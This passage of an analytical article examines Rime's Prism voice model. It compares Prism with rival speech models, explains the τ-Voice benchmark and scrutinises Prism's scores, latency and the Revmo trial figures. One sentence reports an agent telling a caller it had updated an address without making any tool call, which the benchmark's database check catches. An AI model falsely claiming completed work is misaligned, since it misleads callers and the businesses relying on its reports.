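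Voxtral 3 also illustrates the difference between running a model in-house and having open access to its weights. Mistral published the weights for every earlier Voxtral but not for this one, as Bartlett (2026) pointed out in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*. The title suggests that the model runs only on Mistral's servers, but Mistral's own description includes self-deployment. A customer can presumably get the model under a contract, as with Coda, but can't experiment with it first or keep using it on their own terms.

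Salesforce took the opposite approach in December. *SOV-Omni-1-Mini*, from Salesforce Sovereign Intelligence, has 31 billion parameters (weights), takes in English audio and can issue tool calls. Anyone can download it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. The download page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, includes an instruction users can give a coding agent to fine-tune the model on their own data.

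SOV-Omni-1-Mini outputs only text, so by itself it isn't a speech-to-speech model. A company could add Coda and run both in-house. The result would be a half-cascade, and Prism's documented features suggest that it has the same design. The company would have to connect the parts, detect the ends of turns and handle interruptions itself, all of which Prism includes.

Salesforce's model would also need a larger GPU than PersonaPlex. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, so its 31 billion parameters would take up 62 GB before it processed any audio, compared with 14 GB for PersonaPlex's 7 billion. PersonaPlex would fit on a 24 GB graphics card, while Salesforce's model would have to run on a data-centre GPU or be compressed. Rime doesn't give Prism's size in the release, so a buyer can't make this rough estimate for it.

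Salesforce released its model about five weeks after Prism, so it doesn't affect who was first. But the model's download page labels it with the name of an older design, Ultravox, which gives a language model audio input in much the same way. Ultravox had open weights long before Prism, so a company with enough skill could have fine-tuned an audio-input model and added a voice well before October 2026.

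### Does Prism deserve the word "first"?

The table sets Prism beside these models on the points that matter most to a business that wants its own phone agent.

| Model | Takes in audio directly | Fine-tuning | In-house use | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi (2024) | Yes | Anyone with the weights | Yes | None built in |
| PersonaPlex (2026) | Yes | Anyone with the weights | Yes | None described |
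| Voxtral 3 (October 2026) | Probably transcribes first | No weights to download | Yes, according to Mistral | Yes |
| Prism (October 2026) | Probably | By Rime, for selected partners | Promised, but no public image by 25 November | Yes |
| SOV-Omni-1-Mini (December 2026) | Yes, but replies in text | Anyone with the weights | Yes | Yes |

"Fine-tunable" can mean that the customer's own engineers are able to change the weights. Moshi met that standard two years before Prism, and Prism didn't meet it in November, when Rime was still working on a way for customers to submit training data. The word can also mean that the vendor will train the model for a customer. Prism meets that looser standard, because Rime tuned a version for the Revmo trial. A bank may prefer this arrangement, since it has call recordings but probably no staff who know how to train speech models.

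"Frontier" is harder to define. In the release, Rime applies it to OpenAI's GPT as well as to Prism. Moshi and PersonaPlex, with 7 billion parameters and no documented tools, are hard to count as frontier models in late 2026. It is also unclear whether Prism qualifies, because it launched in one language with four voices, and the only comparison in the release is a trial with a single company. The label is fair if Prism performs on a par with the best voice models from OpenAI and Google, but "specialized" would be more accurate if it only beats them on narrow tasks after fine-tuning.

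Rime's argument that customers can't fine-tune rival models would fail if OpenAI, Google or Amazon had already tuned a voice model for a single customer, and such work often happens under private contracts. A company that already buys from one of them should ask whether it offers this before accepting Rime's comparison. The claim that Prism is "the only model that is dynamically trained on your own calls" is especially hard to defend, because Rime would need to know about every private arrangement in the industry.

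At launch, Prism could defensibly be called the first commercial speech-to-speech service for business calls whose vendor will fine-tune it for the customer, provided no larger vendor had quietly done the same. That claim is narrower than Rime's headline. Moshi and PersonaPlex gave developers a model to build on, and Ultravox gave them only part of one. Rime offered a commercial service with turn detection and tool calls, said it would also train the model on the customer's own calls, and added reply review two weeks later. None of the earlier models in the table offered that combination. In-house use would make it more distinctive, once Rime publishes an image that customers can run.

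## How Prism performed in tests

Whether Prism counts as a frontier model depends on how well it handles calls. Rime has published Prism's scores on τ-Voice, a benchmark of simulated customer-service calls in which every model gets the same tasks. It has also published results from an ordering trial with the company Revmo that used a version of Prism fine-tuned for the job.

### How τ-Voice works

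*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 tasks: 114 for a shop, 50 for an airline and 114 for a telecom company. In one shop task, a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address.

A language model, GPT-4.1, writes the customer's lines, including the odd "um", and a text-to-speech model voices them. Software then reduces the sound to telephone quality and may add noise. The agent receives this audio and uses tools to look up and change records in the shop's simulated database. At the end of the call, software compares the database with the correct final version. The agent fails the task if either the puzzle exchange or the new address is missing. A language model also checks whether the agent told the caller what it was supposed to.

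The database check catches agents that claim to have done something they didn't do. In one call, an agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call. A human listener might have counted that call as a success.

In τ-Voice, the simulated caller reads the agent's transcript instead of listening to its voice, so Prism could misread "5/6" aloud or apologize in a bored voice without lowering its score. The test measures whether Prism understands callers and completes their requests, but not the quality of its voice, which is Rime's traditional strength.

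Ray and colleagues ran the calls under two sets of conditions:

| | Clean | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Accents | American | Several, from different countries |
| Background | Silent | Chatter or traffic, plus about one sudden noise a minute |
| Phone line | Telephone quality | Telephone quality, with muffling and about 2% of the audio missing |
| Caller's behaviour | Waits for the agent to finish | Interrupts, says "mm-hmm", coughs and talks to other people |

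The jigsaw call, which took place on a noisy street, shows why the realistic version is harder. Google's Gemini Live started talking before the customer had finished explaining the problem. When the customer interrupted a minute later, Gemini stopped, then said nothing for five seconds. It also answered when the customer said "Give me a moment" to someone else.

### Scores in early 2026

The table gives the share of tasks each model completed on a single attempt. For the voice models, the clean score comes before the realistic one.

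| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-realtime-1.5 | 71% / 45% | 48% / 40% | 28% / 21% | 49% / 35% |
| xAI Grok voice agent | 48% / 39% | 46% / 36% | 58% / 40% | 51% / 38% |
| Google Gemini Live 2.5 | 45% / 30% | 28% / 30% | 20% / 18% | 31% / 26% |
| GPT-4.1, by text | 76% | 53% | 34% | 54% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning, by text | 81% | 83% | 90% | 85% |

Voice agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic audio, while a text-based reasoning model completed 85%. These models are now old, but the pattern helps in interpreting Prism's results. The gap between the two text models was by far the widest in telecom, at 56 points, compared with 5 in retail. This suggests that the telecom tasks depend heavily on multi-step reasoning.

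Many calls failed at the identity check because agents got names and email addresses wrong, even when the caller spelled them out, and could do nothing useful afterwards. To check whether the simulated caller was to blame, two people reviewed 91 failed calls. They attributed to the agent 79% of the failures in tasks that were hard by voice even with clean audio, and 90% of those in tasks that became hard only with realistic audio.

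In the retail tests, adding accents to otherwise clean calls lowered Grok's score by 18 points and Gemini's by only one. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, treats robustness to accents as an accessibility issue because an agent without it fails some groups of callers much more often than others. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the results are only a rough guide to how real speakers would fare.

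### Version 2.0 and the later rankings

τ-Voice has since changed enough that old and new scores don't belong in one ranking. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses version 2.0 and charts it separately from 1.0. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* confirms the original split of 50, 114 and 114 tasks and describes the new set-up. The table compares that set-up with the one in the original paper.

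| | Original paper | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 airline, 114 retail, 114 telecom | 50 in each domain |
| Simulated caller | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort |
| Caller's voices | Seven | Two |
| Time limit | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Attempts at each task | One, or two in retail | Three, averaged |

Artificial Analysis also discards and reruns a call if the simulated caller contradicts its instructions. An agent no longer fails a task because of such a mistake by the caller, so the same agent would probably score higher than before. The longer time limit should also help. But the remaining tasks could be harder than the ones removed, so there is no simple way to convert an old score into a new one.

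In December 2026, Salesforce's open-weight SOV-Omni-1-Mini, which needs a separate voice, was reported at 44.9% on version 2.0, twelfth overall.

τ-Voice also makes up a quarter of Artificial Analysis's Speech to Speech Index. The other three quarters are spoken reasoning questions, people's preferences after live conversations, and the share of those conversations in which the model made the right final tool call. The lead changed hands twice in the six weeks before Prism's launch. According to Blake (2026), in *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking went to the top on 15 September with 82.6, ahead of GPT-Live-1 Astra at 81.5. A month later, Riley (2026) reported in SiliconANGLE that Grok had overtaken both. The new Grok cost $0.08 a minute through its API, as Levytam (2026), in *Grok Voice 3.0 Launches With Improved Call Handling and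 Sub-Second Latency*, noted.

The index includes only models with results in all four parts. Gemini's score of 82.6 is not the percentage of calls it completed, despite the percent sign in Blake's headline, and it can't be compared with a τ-Voice score.

### Prism's τ-Voice scores

Rime reports that Prism completed 56.6% of τ-Voice tasks overall, 17 to 30 percentage points more than realtime models from OpenAI and Google that do no extra reasoning before they answer. On the telecom tasks, Rime reports that Prism completed 82.5% and OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 completed 45.6%.

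The telecom scores suggest that Rime's figures almost certainly come from the original task set rather than version 2.0. The original has 114 telecom tasks, so Prism's 82.5% matches 94 successes and GPT-Live-1's 45.6% matches 52. Two arbitrary percentages would both fit 114 tasks only about 1% of the time. Version 2.0 has 50 telecom tasks with three attempts each, and neither score is possible with 150 attempts. The closest possible scores are 82.0% and 82.7% for Prism, and 45.3% and 46.0% for GPT-Live-1. Prism's 56.6% therefore doesn't show that it would beat SOV-Omni-1-Mini's 44.9% on version 2.0.

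Prism's telecom score is much higher than its overall score, so it must have done worse elsewhere. How much worse depends on how the overall score combines the three domains:

| What counts equally | Calculation | Airline and retail together |
|---|---|---|
| Each domain | (3 × 56.6 − 82.5) ÷ 2 | 44% |
| Each task | (278 × 56.6 − 114 × 82.5) ÷ 164 | 39% |

The 44% figure is more likely, because Ray and colleagues' own averages match those calculated by weighting the domains equally. A single run that counted each task equally also couldn't produce 56.6%, since 157 successes out of 278 is 56.5% and 158 is 56.8%.

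Prism's average of 44% in airline and retail is unremarkable. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5, released in February 2026, averaged about 60% in those domains with clean audio and 43% with realistic audio. Prism was therefore well behind an OpenAI model released eight months earlier if Rime used clean audio, and about level with it if Rime used realistic audio.

Rime seems more likely to have used realistic audio, because the rivals' scores of 27% to 40% are close to the 26% and 35% that Google's and OpenAI's models got with realistic audio in the original paper. OpenAI's model had already reached 49% with clean audio, and its successors should not do worse. This is weak evidence, though, because Rime may have tested different models with different settings.

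Prism's lead in the overall score comes largely from telecom, so a phone company would have good reason to try it, but a shop would have much less. GPT-Live-1 would match Prism's 56.6% overall if it averaged 62% in airline and retail.

### Why did Prism do so well in telecom?

The 37-point gap between Prism and GPT-Live-1 in telecom is too large to be luck, since the margin of error with 114 tasks each is about 12 points. But 82.5% is a surprising score for a fast voice model, because GPT-4.1, using text and no reasoning, scored only 34% in the same domain.

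Prism may contain a better language model than GPT-4.1, which was already old when Ray and colleagues tested it. Rime may also have trained Prism on similar support procedures, which would help a telecom customer whose procedures resemble those in the test. Or the test tasks themselves may have got into the training data, which could happen to any developer by accident because Sierra's code and tasks are public. Someone could check this by changing the plans, prices and faults in the telecom tasks and running them again. A model that had learned general troubleshooting should score about the same, while one that had been trained on the answers would do worse.

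The settings for GPT-Live-1 could also account for part of the gap. In its version 2.0 tests, Artificial Analysis follows Sierra's recommended set-up and adds instructions for the voice model to pass reasoning and tool calls to the larger model behind it. Without those instructions, a test might mostly measure how well the small, fast model performs on its own. The choice of larger model also matters, since Artificial Analysis lists two, Astra and Sol.

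Reasoning settings have a similar effect on OpenAI's other voice models. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, gives two scores for GPT-Realtime-2 on Big Bench Audio, a set of 1,000 spoken logic and counting questions:

| Reasoning effort | Correct answers | Time to produce audio |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 71.8% | 1.12 s |
| High | 96.6% | 2.33 s |

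Those questions are not phone calls, so the difference on τ-Voice could be larger or smaller. But Rime's lead of 17 to 30 points is over models without extra reasoning, and changing the setting shifted GPT-Realtime-2's score by 25 points on those questions. The comparison is fair for a company that needs an answer in about half a second, but one whose callers will wait two seconds for a correct refund would also need to see how Prism compares with the slower settings.

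With a score of 44% on τ-Voice, Prism would fail more than half of the simulated airline and retail calls, so it may still be far from ready to work alone. The test gives no credit for partly finished tasks, and in a real business a person could take over many of the failed calls. But the test is also easier than real calls in some ways. Its callers are more patient than real ones and never forget anything, and its tools respond instantly, so the agent never has to fill the silence while a refund system takes fourteen seconds to respond.

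Two newer tests from Artificial Analysis are closer to specific jobs Rime wants Prism to do. One, τ-Banking, has 97 requests that an agent can resolve only by searching a bank's 698 documents. In the other, τ-Entity, the agent phones a customer to collect one missing detail, such as an email address or a medication. To pass a task, the agent must get the detail exactly right on three separate calls, one ordinary, one with heavy line noise and one with heavily altered speech. An agent that succeeded 90% of the time on each call would pass 73% of the tasks if its errors were independent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). For the electricity company that needs a twelve-digit account number, a τ-Entity score would be more useful than an average over airline, retail and telecom calls.

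### How quickly Prism answers

Rime reports a reaction time of about 300 milliseconds and, in the τ-Voice test, 0.57 seconds to first audio. Time to first audio is the wait a caller experiences, including the time Prism takes to decide that the caller has finished. The reaction time is shorter, so it presumably covers only part of that wait, such as the time Prism needs to start replying once it has decided to speak. If so, the other 270 milliseconds go on turn detection and on moving audio between the test software and Rime's servers.

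Prism responds in 0.57 seconds, slightly over the half-second that the DeepLearning.AI article gives as the upper limit for comfortable conversation. That is about twice as fast as GPT-Realtime-2 with minimal reasoning, though the comparison is rough because the two timings come from different tests.

The 0.57-second figure is also not directly comparable with the latency scores in the τ-Voice paper, which were 0.90 seconds for OpenAI, 1.14 for Google and 1.15 for xAI. Those scores average the time the agent takes to answer and the time it takes to stop talking when the caller interrupts. A model that answered in 1.2 seconds and stopped in 0.6 would score 0.90.

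An average can hide long waits. If nine replies began after 0.4 seconds and the tenth after 2.1, the average would be 0.57 seconds, but the caller would remember the tenth. The first sound may also be filler. If an agent says "Let me check that for you" after half a second and gives the balance three seconds later, its time to first audio is half a second, even though the caller waited more than three seconds for the answer.

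Fast responses are easier to achieve if the agent interrupts callers. In the realistic calls, Grok interrupted callers 84 times for every 100 turns. OpenAI's model was the quickest and interrupted only 14 times per 100 turns, but it correctly ignored coughs, "mm-hmm" and remarks to other people only 6% of the time, compared with 57% for Grok. None of the three models both answered reliably and judged well when to keep quiet. A buyer would need the same figures for Prism to know whether its 0.57-second response time comes with similar problems.

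Reply review would add to that wait, and so would the longer minimum silence for callers whom Prism keeps interrupting.

### The Revmo trial

In the launch release, Rime describes a "real-world enterprise trial" with Revmo that compared a fine-tuned Prism with "OpenAI's GPT" on ordering calls. The results were:

| Measure | OpenAI | Prism | Difference | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmations and pickup methods | 68% | 100% | 32 points | 47% |
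| Calls without dead air | 66% | 88% | 22 points | 33% |

The relative gain is 47%, which is the difference of 32 divided by OpenAI's score of 68. The improvement looks larger when expressed as failures, since calls with dead air fell from 34% to 12%, a drop of about two thirds.

These improvements would be valuable to a restaurant. A customer who hangs up without confirming an order may not come to collect it, and the kitchen has to know whether the food is for pickup or delivery. But a confirmed order can still be wrong, for example if the agent reads back the wrong size of pizza and a distracted customer says "yeah". Rime says Prism won on "every critical business metric tested", but gives no figures in the release for correct orders, completed sales or callers who hung up.

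The identical scores for order confirmations and pickup methods are also curious. Rime may have combined them into a single measure. If it counted them separately, the same calls probably failed on both, perhaps because they ended before the agent reached either step. The share of OpenAI calls with dead air, 34%, is close to the 32% that failed on the order measures. One fault, such as a slow connection to the menu system, could have caused the silence and made callers give up. In that case, the results would reflect how the OpenAI model was connected more than the model's own ability. Rime could settle this by publishing how many calls with dead air also lacked a confirmation.

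### Where does "50%" come from?

The release's subtitle says Prism outperforms "leading S2S models in key tasks by 50%". The closest figure in the release is the 47% relative gain in order confirmations, which rounds up to 50%. The dead-air gain is 33%, and the two average 40%.

Prism could not have scored 50% higher than OpenAI's model on the order measure, because OpenAI's model scored 68% and one and a half times that is 102%. On dead air, a 50% gain would have required Prism to score 99%, but it scored 88%. The subtitle also refers to "models", but the trial included only one OpenAI model.

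On τ-Voice, Prism's overall score is 43% to 113% higher than those of the OpenAI and Google models without extra reasoning, and its telecom score is 81% higher than GPT-Live-1's. Rime may have had these gains in mind, some above 50% and some below, but its release mentions only Revmo. Rime could accurately have written "up to 47% in a trial with one customer."

### What else could explain the Revmo results

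Rime's release doesn't include the number of calls. If OpenAI's 68% and 66% describe the same set of calls, there were at least 38, because no smaller number produces both percentages after rounding. Fifty calls would fit all the results exactly, as would many larger numbers.

The number of calls matters most for the perfect score. If an agent makes no mistakes in n calls, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n. The margin of error on the dead-air result also shrinks with more calls. For two groups of n calls each, with success rates p and q, it is roughly 1.96 × √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) ÷ n).

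| Calls handled by each model | Plausible dead-air gain | Highest plausible rate of missing confirmations with Prism |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 to 38 points | 6% |
| 500 | 17 to 27 points | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 20 to 24 points | 0.06% |

Even with 50 calls, Prism's advantage is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. A chain taking 10,000 orders a day could miss anywhere from 0 to 600 confirmations. These ranges also assume that both models received similar calls. If OpenAI's model had taken calls during the Friday dinner rush and Prism on quiet weekday afternoons, the comparison would have been unfair, and more calls would have made the result look more precise without making it more accurate. The usual solution is to assign each incoming call to one of the models at random.

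The instructions could matter as much as the model. A developer can ask for order confirmation and a question about pickup in one sentence: "Before ending the call, read back the order and ask whether the customer wants pickup or delivery." If OpenAI's model had no such instruction, while Prism had learned the routine from Revmo's calls, adding one might have closed much of the gap. The result is much better evidence for fine-tuning if OpenAI's model had the instruction and still skipped the step in a third of calls.

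Artificial Analysis controls for this in its Speech Agent Arena, where a person carries out the same task, such as ordering two pizzas and a side for under $45 including delivery, with two models whose identities are hidden. Both models get the same instructions and tools. The person then chooses the better call, and language models check whether the agent placed the right order. Artificial Analysis leaves out calls where the person abandoned or changed the task, so the model isn't penalized for them. A version of this test with Revmo's menu would show whether Prism places the right orders, in addition to whether it confirms them.

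"OpenAI's GPT" could refer to several products. *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?* (Brückner, 2026) says GPT-Live-1 arrived in OpenAI's API on 10 September, so Revmo could have used it before Prism's launch, but it could just as easily have used an older realtime model. The choice would affect dead air in particular, because GPT-Live-1 can keep talking while a larger model works on the answer, whereas GPT-Realtime-2 at high reasoning effort takes more than two seconds to produce any sound. If Revmo counted a two-second silence as dead air, an ordinary reply could fail because of that setting alone.

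Finally, the trial compared a model trained for the job with one that, judging by Rime's description, was not. This is a reasonable test for a customer choosing between a fine-tuned Prism and an off-the-shelf alternative, but it can't separate the quality of Prism from the benefit of fine-tuning. Separating them would require at least two more versions in the trial. The scores below are invented, except for the two that Rime reported.

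| Version | Calls with order confirmed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, as used in the trial | 68% (reported) |
| OpenAI, with instructions improved for Revmo's calls | 92% |
| Prism before fine-tuning | 80% |
| Prism after fine-tuning | 100% (reported) |

With these numbers, fine-tuning would add 20 points to Prism, but better instructions would add 24 to OpenAI's model at far lower cost. Revmo would then be paying for the last eight points, which might still be worthwhile at thousands of orders a day. If the untuned Prism had scored 98%, Revmo could have skipped the fine-tuning.
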